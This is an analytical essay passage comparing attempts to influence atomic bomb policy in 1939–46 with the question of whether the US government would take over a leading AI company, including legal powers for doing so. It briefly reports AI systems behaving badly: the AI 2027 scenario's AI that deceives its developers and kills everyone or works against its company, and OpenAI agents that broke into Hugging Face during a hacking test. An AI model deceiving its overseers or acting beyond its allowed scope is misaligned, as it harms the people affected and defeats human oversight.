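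The head of security at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secret of the bomb. Rotblat showed that details in it were false, and the security chief conceded that the file was worthless. But Rotblat had broken a rule by meeting somebody in Santa Fe, which left him vulnerable, and the security chief insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

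Holdren's *Retrospective* calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed. His departure did not affect the work. It might have influenced his colleagues if they had known the reason, but that is hard to judge. By Rotblat's account, many of those who shared his doubts stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, hoped it would save American lives or feared for their careers. Most of the others were content to let somebody else decide how to use it.

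### The Interim Committee and the Franck Report

In May 1945 Secretary of War Henry Stimson, with President Truman's approval, created the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Interim Committee* (2014), the committee's official job covered temporary wartime controls, publicity, and plans for postwar research and legislation. In practice it also advised on using the bomb. The physicists Fermi, Robert Oppenheimer, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence served as its scientific panel.

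Lawrence suggested on 31 May that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. According to OSTI, the group rejected the idea because the bomb might fail, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and the weapon would lose its power to shock. The group recommended dropping the bomb without warning on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, and Stimson took that recommendation to Truman on 6 June.

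Compton told his laboratory in Chicago what the committee had concluded. A group of scientists under the physicist James Franck, including Szilard, then wrote a reply, which they finished on 11 June (Nuclear Museum, *The Franck Report*, 2017). They warned that other countries might have nuclear bombs within ten years and proposed demonstrating the bomb to international observers in a desert or on a barren island.

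Their main argument was about the arms race rather than the people the bomb would kill. In the passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2011), they wrote that the race would get a "flying start" unless governments reached an agreement immediately after the first demonstration. If a race was coming anyway, they argued, the United States should delay its start for as long as possible and use the time to extend its lead. Stimson might have been sympathetic to this argument, but accepting it meant giving up a weapon that might end the war in exchange for an agreement that nobody had begun to negotiate.

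The scientific panel disagreed with Franck, advising on 16 June that no technical demonstration would end the war. The four physicists also recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it and inviting their suggestions for cooperation, which the committee had not planned to do (Nuclear Museum, *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, 1945). Gosling recounts that on 21 June the committee accepted the panel's view on military use but reduced the consultation to a remark for Truman to make at his coming meeting with the other leaders. At that meeting, in Potsdam, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new and unusually destructive weapon.

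Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy, could not change the plan even though he sat on the committee. He had second thoughts and wrote on 27 June that Japan should get two or three days' warning.

### Britain's right to refuse

Unlike any of these advisers, the British government had a written right of veto. It came from the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which ended a period of quarrels over atomic cooperation. In the text given by Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement*, Roosevelt and Churchill promised never to use the weapon against each other, not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent", and not to pass information to other countries unless both agreed.

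At the end of April 1945, Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, Britain's military representative in Washington, told London that the Americans would soon need Britain's answer on using the bomb against Japan. Churchill took almost three weeks to answer Anderson's first note on the question and another four weeks to return the draft instructions. He initialled the final version on 1 July.

Three days later, the Combined Policy Committee, which the two governments had set up to run the collaboration, met at the Pentagon. *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (Bundy and Makins, 1945) records Wilson's statement that Britain agreed to the use of the weapon against Japan. He attached no conditions about warnings, targets or the number of bombs. Hymans points out that this consent covered Hiroshima, Nagasaki and any further cities the Americans might have wanted to bomb.

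Some British officials who knew about the bomb wanted more than this. Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, went to Stimson on his own initiative to suggest giving Japan 48 hours' warning. But Churchill kept the subject from almost everyone else. Clement Attlee, who replaced him as prime minister in late July, said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon.

Historians disagree about why Churchill consented so readily. The official British histories suggest that Britain was too weak to do anything else. Other historians think he wanted the bomb as a threat against the Soviet Union. Hymans thinks Churchill didn't understand how much the weapon would change until he read the full report of the first test on 22 July, and cites the slow replies as evidence. This is plausible, but the replies may also have been slow because Germany surrendered during those weeks and Churchill was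 fighting a general election. Hymans finds it hard to imagine Britain vetoing an attack that the Americans were determined to make. He thinks the real chance was in 1944, when American plans were still vague and British officials could have argued for international control without a confrontation.

### The poll, the petition and Kyoto

By July the Chicago scientists had few ways left to influence how the bomb would be used. On 12 July Compton had 150 of them polled on the question. Only 23 chose whatever military use would be most effective in bringing about a prompt surrender. The largest group, 69, wanted "a military demonstration in Japan" followed by another chance to surrender before full use of the weapon. Another 39 preferred a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, 16 wanted a public demonstration but no military use, and 3 wanted to keep the bomb secret and not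 use it. The poll is hard to interpret because a "military demonstration" could mean anything from a blast over an empty bay to an attack on a city. Compton took the result as broad support for military use, although most of the 69 probably had something milder in mind than the bombing of Hiroshima.

Szilard meanwhile organised a petition to Truman. Hiroshima & Nagasaki Remembered's *The Bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki Historical Documents* lists two versions, dated 3 and 17 July. The later one, with 70 signatures, asked the president not to use the bomb unless the Allies had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels, so it passed through Groves's office. Groves had once wanted to lock Szilard up as a security risk, and only Stimson had prevented it. Groves held the petition until 1 August, and Truman, who was at Potsdam, did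 not see it before the bombing.

Stimson was much more effective when he objected to a target. In *Target Committee Recommendations*, Derry and Ramsey (1945) reported to Groves that a study had narrowed sixteen areas of Japan to four. Kyoto, the former capital, was a preferred target because it was large and bombers had barely hit it. Stimson removed it from the list at the end of May, arguing that it was a centre of Japanese culture and religion.

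Groves kept trying to put Kyoto back on the target list. On 21 July George Harrison, Stimson's assistant, cabled Stimson at Potsdam that his military advisers still wanted the city, and Stimson refused again. He then secured Truman's support, telling him that destroying Kyoto might leave the Japanese so bitter that they would turn towards the Soviet Union after the war. The planners added Nagasaki to the list, and the second bomb fell there on 9 August. Stimson's decision saved a city of about a million people but did not reduce the number of bombs dropped.

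### Congress and the Atomic Energy Act

When the war ended, the Army was in charge of an industry that had no permanent legal basis. In August 1945 the four physicists on the scientific panel wrote to Stimson that the country could not rely on scientific superiority for its safety and would have to find a way to prevent future wars (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945, *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee*).

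The War Department was already preparing a law. Two of its lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, drafted it and attended the Interim Committee's meeting of 19 July, according to Atomic Archive's *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* (1945). Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill in October. It would have given control of atomic energy to a part-time commission with wide powers, on which serving military officers could sit, and set long prison sentences for security breaches. May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, tried to finish the public hearings in one day.

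Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supported the May-Johnson bill, but many younger scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos thought it would prolong military control and make normal research impossible. They could now speak in public because everybody knew the bomb existed, and they had become minor celebrities. They formed local associations, went to Washington, explained atomic physics to members of Congress and gave interviews to newspapers. The associations soon joined to form the Federation of American Scientists.

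The pressure gave the bill's other opponents time to organise. Truman withdrew his support, and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired a new Senate committee on atomic energy, introduced a rival bill in December that put five full-time civilian commissioners in charge. Supporters of military control fought back, and their case became stronger in February 1946 when the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Senators tightened the secrecy provisions and added a committee through which the armed forces could appeal against the commission's decisions. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army at the start of 1947.

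The scientists won civilian control, but they did not get the open system many of them wanted. The commission owned all fissile material and the plants that made it. All information about weapons and fissile material was secret unless the commission released it, and passing it on with intent to harm the United States could carry the death penalty. The state's monopoly over atomic energy was in some ways more complete than it had been during the war.

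The Act also broke a promise to Britain. A later US State Department record quotes the Hyde Park memorandum as saying that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat until both sides agreed to end it. Few people in Washington knew about this promise. Even Stimson had to ask the British for a copy of the memorandum in July 1945, and Churchill sent him a photograph of it in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. Congress voted to stop sharing atomic information without knowing what Roosevelt had agreed to. Britain gave up its right of consent in January 1948.

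### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The idea of international control came back in March 1946, in a report by a group under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity authority. Oppenheimer supplied much of the technical thinking. The group proposed an international agency that would own uranium mines and operate the dangerous plants. It argued that inspectors alone could not reliably tell a peaceful programme from a military one.

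Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch insisted on punishment for violators and said that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The Americans would keep their bombs until the system was working. After Baruch announced the plan in June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then discuss controls. The Soviets also refused to give up the veto.

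Neither government would take the first risky step. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own work while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to disarm with no way to check what the Soviets were doing. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without them. Softer terms might not have won Soviet agreement, because Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 and already had the American design.

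### What the successful attempts had in common

Three obvious explanations for success are that people acted early, held formal authority or had something the project needed. The table uses these factors to compare the attempts to change American policy. It also includes Britain's MAUD report of 1941.

| Attempt | Timing | Formal authority | Needed by the decision-makers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
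| Szilard's secrecy plan, 1939 | Very early | None | Nothing | Joliot published |
| Breit's committee, 1940 | Early | Weak, but editors cooperated | Expert judgement of papers | Sensitive US papers stopped appearing |
| MAUD report, 1941 | Early | None | Evidence that a bomb was feasible | Faster American effort |
| Bohr, 1944 | A year or more before use | None | Little | Proposal rejected |
| Rotblat, 1944 | Eight months before use | None | One physicist's work | No change |
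| Franck Report and petition, 1945 | Weeks before use | None | Little by then | No change in use |
| Bard, 1945 | Six weeks before use | Adviser | Nothing | No change |
| Britain, 1945 | One month before use | Right of consent | Its agreement | Unconditional approval |
| Stimson on Kyoto, 1945 | Two months before use | Strong | His approval | Kyoto spared, Nagasaki added |
| Scientists and Congress, 1945–46 | After the war | Congress could legislate | Scientific advice and staff | Civilian commission |

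Acting early did not guarantee success. Szilard in 1939 and Bohr in 1944 both acted early, but failed because they depended on somebody who disagreed with them. Breit succeeded a year after Szilard with much the same plan. By then France was collapsing, which had changed minds, and he needed the cooperation of only the editors of American journals rather than every laboratory in the free world.

Formal authority explains the Kyoto decision well, but Britain is a clear exception. Churchill had a right of consent but chose not to bargain with it, and the officials who wanted to bargain could not use it. An outside partner's legal right therefore gives it influence only if whoever controls that right is willing to use it.

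The idea that influence came from having something the project needed fits the MAUD report and Oppenheimer's success in getting Groves to adopt a neglected method of enriching uranium. It fits the scientists' victory in 1946 less well. They acted late and had no vote, but the public wanted to hear from them and Congress was openly deciding the question for the first time. The laboratories also needed to keep their staff in peacetime, though it is hard to say how much that mattered.

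Whether a request succeeded seems to have depended more on how much it would hinder the project than on any of these factors. Secrecy in 1940 and the MAUD report helped the people who wanted an American bomb. Sparing Kyoto meant choosing another city, and the civilian commission went on making weapons. Bohr, Franck and Szilard's petitioners wanted the government to accept a delay or a limit on its use of the bomb, and none of them succeeded. Ten cases are too few to prove a rule, especially as quiet successes leave less evidence than famous failures. They also don't show what would have happened if somebody with the power to stop the project had tried, because neither president wanted to and Congress knew too little.

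## Would a local takeoff lead a government to take over the leading AI company?

Roosevelt had to build an atomic industry from scratch. A president who faced a local takeoff would find the technology already working inside a private company with its own investors, customers and staff. The argument that the president would take the company over has four premises:

1. The AI would decide military power.
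2. The government would see this in time.
3. The government would be able to act.
4. The government would prefer takeover to regulating the company or buying from it.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 41 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is only 66 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that someone can find every step likely without being justified in calling the conclusion inevitable.

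### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, calls a government takeover inevitable. He made the best-known version of the argument in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He thinks the American government will not let a start-up develop superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) on its own, whoever is president, and he describes this as a prediction rather than a recommendation.

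He expects the government to respond slowly at first and then suddenly, as it did to COVID-19 in early 2020. Officials played down the virus until just before it hit, but within a few weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 per cent of national output. He sees the same pattern in Szilard's warnings about the bomb, which officials took seriously only after experiments had convinced most physicists. He thinks a frightening demonstration might change minds about AI, such as a model hacking critical systems or helping a novice make a biological weapon, as might the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading American companies.

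Most of the chapter argues that a private company could not be left in charge. Superintelligence would probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, so building it would in effect be a defence project. A chief executive in control of it might be able to overthrow the government. Competing companies would struggle to slow down together if a safety problem appeared, and regulators used to spending years on standards could not keep up with a situation that changed every week. Aschenbrenner particularly stresses the risk of theft. Keeping model weights from Chinese intelligence would require vetting and constantly monitoring staff, securing buildings and physically defending data centres, and he thinks this alone would justify a government project.

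Aschenbrenner envisages a looser project than the word "nationalisation" suggests. AI companies, cloud providers and the government might form a joint venture, which the companies would join more or less voluntarily. Their relationship with the Pentagon could resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, but they would not necessarily become government employees. The project would be centralised, with mixed ownership, and he admits that it would be far more private than any earlier programme for weapons of mass destruction.

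| What he expected | His date | Position in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI brings big technology companies over $100 billion a year | 2025 or 2026 | Probably met, if he meant the companies together |
| A frightening demonstration | Before the project starts | Claude Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face breach both qualify |
| A formidable Chinese state effort | Before the project starts | Competitive Chinese models, but little sign of an all-out push |
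| Washington asks whether it needs an AI Manhattan Project | 2026 or 2027 | Asked early, but not yet the main question |
| The project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | No such project |
| An intelligence explosion | 2028 or 2029 | Not yet due |
| Superintelligence | 2030 | Not yet due |

*How did Leopold do?* (2026) discusses a scorecard, compiled by an AI model in March 2026, that rated revenue as his clearest miss. That rating now looks wrong. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed 65 billion dollars, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI's was near 70 billion. Both reports rest on unnamed sources, but if they are roughly right, the companies' combined annualised revenue passed 100 billion dollars at about the time he expected.

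Aschenbrenner's forecasts about China did worse. Commenters on the scorecard pointed out that Chinese spending on AI is still small compared with American spending, and that Beijing has discouraged imports of Nvidia's chips, which a government racing for superintelligence would presumably want. This is a serious gap in the forecast because much of the urgency in his argument comes from the race with China.

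Washington began discussing a national AI project sooner than Aschenbrenner expected. In late 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites this as a sign that the government may want more control, but the commission's recommendation is not binding. The period Aschenbrenner gave for the project itself has only just begun, so it is too early to judge that prediction.

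### The route to state control in *AI 2027*

Aschenbrenner left open how the government would go from first becoming alarmed to starting a project. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, describes those steps. In it, an American company called OpenBrain stays three to nine months ahead of its rivals.

In late 2026 the Department of Defense starts buying cyber, data analysis and research services from OpenBrain. In February 2027 the company shows officials Agent-2, a model that is nearly as good as the best human hackers and can run as thousands of copies. Somebody suggests nationalisation, and a staffer drafts a memo of options for the president. His advisers, who come from the technology industry, tell him it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". He settles for adding security requirements to the contract.

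China steals Agent-2's weights soon afterwards. The White House then places military and intelligence personnel on OpenBrain's security team. By May, the contract requires everyone who works on the models to get a security clearance within two months. Some foreigners, people with suspect political views and those who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs or their access. By August the government is wiretapping employees. It also has a plan to use the Defense Production Act to seize the data centres of OpenBrain's American rivals and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 per cent.

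The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain and the government keep racing, and an AI that has been deceiving them kills everyone. In the other, which the summary of *AI 2027* describes, the United States combines its leading AI projects and brings in outside researchers, and a joint committee of company leaders and officials ends up controlling a superintelligence.

The state gains control of OpenBrain through contract terms and security staff, without anyone buying the company out. It adds these in small steps, each a response to the latest scare, much as a series of small approvals committed Roosevelt to the bomb. OpenBrain also benefits from the arrangement. Its rivals ask for regulation to slow it down, but OpenBrain has the president's support, and it is the rivals who might lose their data centres. A company that is far ahead could therefore have good reasons to welcome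 state involvement.

A scenario can show that a route is coherent, but not that it is likely. The AI Futures Project says its uncertainty grows substantially after 2026 and that progress in 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster. In its scenario, China starts to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened.

### Is AI more like a bomb or like electricity?

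The writer Maxwell Tabarrok grants Aschenbrenner's claims that AI investment will grow enormously, that AI will be able to do every intellectual job, and that both matter militarily, but he rejects the conclusion that the government will take over AI development. He argues that the same reasoning would have predicted a Manhattan Project for electricity. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, and a country without it would lose any modern war, yet private firms developed it and still produce most of it. Steel, explosives, computing and the internet have similar histories. Governments buy all of these but often aren't the biggest customer.

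Tabarrok argues that a state can usually protect its military secrets by guarding only the last few steps of production. Building a B-2 bomber takes electricity and jet engines, but a rival with both still cannot build one without the blueprints and the engineers. Nuclear weapons are unusual because governments oversee so much of the supply chain.

Much therefore depends on how much work it takes to adapt a general AI model for military use. Tabarrok thinks AI might be "intelligence on tap", which each user has to combine with its own data, tools and plans. Armed forces already know how to keep these secret. When he wrote in 2024, models did need a lot of help. One could solve only about 2 per cent of a set of real programming problems by itself, but 14 to 23 per cent with extra software.

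One reply is that the extra software is cheap and easy to imitate, whereas training the model is expensive. But the trained model is a file, so it can be copied and stolen in a way that a power station can't. In *AI 2027*, thieves copy about 2.5 terabytes of weights from 25 servers in under two hours. They still need chips to run the stolen model, though, and in the scenario China's research goes at half OpenBrain's pace mainly because it lacks chips.

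Claude Mythos Preview is better evidence against Tabarrok's argument than anything available in 2024. Anthropic built it as a general model, but it could find and exploit software weaknesses well enough to alarm the White House. At least for hacking, a general model is now quite close to being a weapon.

The comparison with electricity also leaves out how concentrated AI capability would be in a local takeoff. Electricity spread through many firms and countries. If a single company had controlled nearly all of the world's supply while foreign armies had none, its government might have behaved differently. Tabarrok's argument explains well why the United States had not nationalised AI by 2026, when several companies were close together, but it is a weaker guide to what would happen if one of them pulled far ahead.

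He and Aschenbrenner also disagree less than they appear to. Aschenbrenner compares the project to Boeing, which developed bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner. He expects private companies to sell civilian uses of superintelligence once the most dangerous period is over. Both men can imagine private firms doing most of the work, and they disagree mainly about whether the state would direct that work or just buy the results.

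AI can be useful to an army and still be far from deciding who wins wars. For example, a model that can break into computers can't necessarily find submarines or shoot down missiles. The claim that AI would make existing arsenals obsolete is a conjecture about systems nobody has built, and it is the least tested part of the argument. But a government might act on the fear that it is true.

### What officials noticed in 2026

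The second Trump administration initially looked unlikely to take over any part of the AI industry. Trump cancelled President Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office. In April 2026, Anthropic declined to release Mythos Preview to the public because of its capabilities. By early May the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to approving new drugs and said officials were working on it "almost full-time", according to Goldman (2026), *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*. The White House had also asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

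Within weeks, one demonstration had changed the policy of a government committed to leaving AI alone. This fits Aschenbrenner's comparison with COVID-19 well. But officials noticed a hacking tool, which was a kind of threat they already understood. The most likely first sign of a local takeoff is faster research inside one company, which would be much harder for them to see.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main federal body for testing AI models, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. But it depends on the companies' cooperation, and in January Congress gave it only up to $10 million to expand. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. Amazon, an Anthropic investor and customer, found a way around some of them, according to the columnist Ross Douthat, quoted in New Savanna's *Big AI vs.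 Big Government in the 21st Century* (2026). The government responded with an export control that barred all foreign nationals from using the models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* describes the order as a blanket ban in practice, because Anthropic could not quickly separate Americans from everyone else.

A government that relies on a company for information cannot learn what the company hasn't noticed. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

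Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach in September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. The breach did not lead President Trump to move towards a takeover. According to another Axios report, he said that month that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He then signed a voluntary accord with the leading companies.

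Even so, a government would probably learn of a local takeoff before it was over. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain briefs the executive branch because only the executive can stop the company, and because officials might find out anyway and be displeased. Real companies have the same incentive to brief the government. The greater danger is that officials will hear about the takeoff but not realise how little time they have.

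### How fast would the government have to move?

On 9 October 1941 Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush to push atomic research as fast as possible. The Army put Groves in charge on 17 September 1942, 343 days later. Suppose a president took as long to get from a decision on AI to a working project with a leader.

*AI 2027* cites METR's finding that the length of task AI models can complete has doubled about every four months since 2024. At that rate, task length would grow about 7-fold in 343 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave a faster doubling time of 89 days, which would mean about 14-fold growth over the same period. If the best model could do 16-hour tasks on the day of the decision, the new head of the project would inherit a model that could do tasks of about three working weeks at the slower rate, or nearly six at the faster one, and plans drawn up for the earlier model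 might be of little use.

This calculation shows only the rough size of the problem. The 16 hours is a lower bound, so nobody knows the true starting point. The 89-day figure predates a correction in March 2026 that cut some recent results by up to 20 per cent. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. Finally, the calculation assumes a steady doubling time, which would not hold in a local takeoff because the leading company would progress faster than the old trend.

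The choice of dates affects the result even more. Counting from 11 October 1939, when Alexander Sachs brought Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, the delay is 1,072 days. At the same doubling times, task lengths would then grow about 450-fold and 4,200-fold, which is not credible as a forecast. If the government reacts in three weeks, as it did to COVID-19, task lengths grow by only 13 to 18 per cent.

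The order against Fable 5 showed that the government can move very fast when it only wants to stop something. Running a research programme is much harder. A president could probably halt a company's work within days if the courts allowed it, and then spend months deciding what to do with the company.

### Could the state run what it had taken?

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks it could not. Just after the Fable order, Marginal Revolution's *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*, a post on the blog he co-writes, listed six limits on what the government can do:

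- It needs the leading companies to stay in business, sell their shares successfully and keep recruiting abroad.
- It wants to use access to American models as a source of influence, so it cannot simply lock them away.
- It has to stay ahead of China.
- Its rules have to be enforceable, and "US citizens only" is not, because a foreigner can hire an American.
- It cannot nationalise the companies and then run them effectively.
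- Chinese and other open models will keep improving whatever it does.

Cowen discloses in *A Dangerous Turn in AI* that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, so he is not a disinterested observer. But the limits are real, and they help explain why the government's interventions in 2026 stopped well short of ownership.

Some of the reasons against a takeover would matter less in a local takeoff. If one company were far ahead, open models would be no substitute for its systems. A president who believed the company held a decisive weapon would not worry much about its share price. Fear of falling behind China could either encourage or discourage a takeover, since Aschenbrenner gives it as a reason for one and Cowen as a reason against.

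The objection about running the companies is harder to answer. Lawfare reports that up to 70 per cent of the technical staff at leading AI companies were born abroad. A project that required security clearances might lose many of them, and others would leave because they disliked the secrecy or the pay. The Manhattan Project suggests a partial answer: the Army hired DuPont to run the plutonium works, and a modern government could take control of a company and keep its managers. But DuPont joined willingly in the middle of a war, and AI researchers who objected could go to a competitor or leave the country.

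Automation might eventually remove the need for most of these people. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's algorithms are improving at ten times the normal rate by June 2027, and losing every human researcher would halve the speed of research. A government that seized the company and lost the entire staff would still be able to do research at about five times the normal rate. Aschenbrenner says in a footnote about coups that a chief executive who wanted to seize power would not need the employees' cooperation, because AI would already have replaced most of them. The same would be true of a government that wanted to seize the company.

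On this view, Cowen's objection weakens as a local takeoff goes on. It was still strong in 2026. Claude "led" only about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development that August, by the company's own rating, and people supervised that work.

Removing the staff would also be dangerous, because the researchers who know how a model was trained are the people most likely to notice that something is wrong with it. In the scenario, human safety researchers write the memo warning that OpenBrain's newest AI is working against the company. If a government had driven those researchers out, the company might still run well, but with nobody left who could tell whether to trust its AI.

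### Why officials might settle for less

A government able to run the company might still prefer not to take it over. Marginal Revolution's *A simple model of AI governance*, a short post from March 2026, predicts that a government that feels it has no say over AI "will lunge and take over the whole thing". It proposes constant, limited interference to give officials some control and the feeling of control. If this is right, testing rules and security requirements make a takeover less likely because they give officials some of the control they want.

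In *AI 2027* the same measures make deeper control easier, because each one puts more officials inside the company. Within a few months in 2026, the government blacklisted Anthropic, arranged to test other companies' models, forced Fable 5 offline and began to discuss owning shares. It could be moving step by step towards control, or finding that it can get what it wants without a takeover. Axios reported that the companies saw cooperation as a way to avoid harsher measures, which suggests that they, at least, believed the government was moving towards control and hoped that cooperating would make a takeover unnecessary.

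The president's advisers may have considerable influence over this decision. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned against nationalisation in June. Company leaders have been less consistent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said early in 2026 that building AGI might be better as a government project, but that this did not seem very likely on the current path. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned that companies would invite nationalisation if they took away everybody's white-collar jobs and refused to help the military. Futurism reported both remarks.

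Only one of the two motives in Karp's warning is about military power. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the major AI companies so that it shares in their profits, and Trump has said that he and Sanders are not far apart on the economics (Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*). The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders also argue, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), for public ownership if investors lose faith in the companies, which would be close to the opposite of a takeoff. The United States could therefore end up owning an AI company even if all four premises were false.

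In a real local takeoff, the government would almost certainly demand control over who could use the model and how the company protected the weights. Whether it went further would probably depend on how the company responded. A leading company that cooperated, as OpenBrain does, would give the president most of what he wanted and little reason to take on the trouble of ownership. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to allow it unrestricted use of its models, when the armed forces could still turn to other suppliers. A takeover seems most likely if a company refuses when it is so far ahead that the armed forces have no comparable supplier.

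## Could the US government legally take over an AI company, and at what cost?

An American president can make an AI company fill defence orders first, stop it from serving foreigners and shut it out of military contracts. No existing law clearly lets a president take over a whole AI company in peacetime. Congress could pass such a law, but the government would have to pay the owners, and it still couldn't force the staff to work for it.

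### The railways in 1917 and the steel mills in 1952

President Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in December 1917, when war freight had jammed the eastern lines. Congress had given him the authority in an Army spending law of August 1916, which let the president take possession of transport systems in wartime. Shareholders kept their shares, and most managers kept their jobs under a government director general. The Federal Control Act of March 1918 based the rent owed to each railway on its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The government handed the railways back in March 1920, having lost roughly a billion dollars.

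Under the same formula, the owners of an AI company might receive almost nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic have lost money for most of their history, and investors value them for profits they might make later.

President Harry Truman had no such law to rely on when he seized most of the steel industry on 8 April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. He claimed the power as president and commander-in-chief. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three on 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met those conditions.

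Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought that a president's power was strongest when Congress had approved an action, uncertain when Congress had said nothing, and weakest when the action went against its wishes. Truman was in the weakest position because in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize industries during strikes. A president who seized an AI company could argue that Congress has never considered the question. The company would probably reply that the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 originally included a power to requisition property, which Congress allowed to lapse in 1953.

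The steel case took 55 days from seizure to judgment. Copying model weights might take only hours, and a court can't reliably undo that the way it can return a steel mill. Even an illegal seizure could therefore give the government most of what it wanted before the courts stopped it.

### What a president can already do

| Power | What it allows | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| DPA priority orders | Making a company accept a defence order and fill it first | A company can refuse a buyer who rejects its usual terms, or an order for something it doesn't supply |
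| DPA allocation | Directing the use of materials, services and facilities | Ownership stays the same; control of a civilian market requires a finding of scarcity |
| Selective Service Act of 1948 | Taking possession of a plant that refuses certain military orders | Applies to "articles or materials" for the armed forces; doubtful for AI models |
| Emergency economic powers | Blocking transactions in which foreigners have an interest | Needs a declared emergency with a foreign source |
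| Export controls | Stopping the transfer of controlled technology to foreigners | Cannot make a company supply anyone |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | Excluding a supplier from sensitive government systems | Gives the government no control over the supplier |
| Invention secrecy orders | Keeping a patent application secret | Covers little that AI companies don't already keep secret |
| A new act of Congress | Transferring ownership | Requires just compensation |

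Presidents have used the Defense Production Act well outside arms production. In early 2001, Bill Clinton and then George W. Bush used it to keep natural gas flowing to a California utility whose suppliers feared they would not be paid. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, an allocation order could require a cloud company to reserve capacity for defence work.

Allocation is probably the most useful existing power for building a centralised project, because data centres are scarce and mostly privately owned. In principle, a president could direct capacity from several companies to one, as the government plans to do in *AI 2027*. Advanced chips might well pass the act's scarcity test. But a transfer on that scale would be new, and the companies that lost capacity would sue for compensation. Most of the act's powers are temporary, so Congress has to keep renewing them.

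The Selective Service Act of 1948, one of the two statutes the Supreme Court mentioned in *Youngstown*, lets the president order goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. If a company refuses, the government can take possession of its plant and run it, paying fair compensation. This fits a company that is far ahead of its rivals and refuses the Pentagon. But a court would have to accept that a model is an "article or material" and that a data centre is the sort of plant Congress had in mind.

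The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency block or regulate dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. OpenAI and Anthropic both have foreign shareholders, so the government might be able to freeze some of their transactions. The act allows confiscation only of property belonging to foreigners involved in hostilities or attacks against the United States. The Supreme Court read the act narrowly in February 2026, when it ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the president couldn't use it to impose tariffs.

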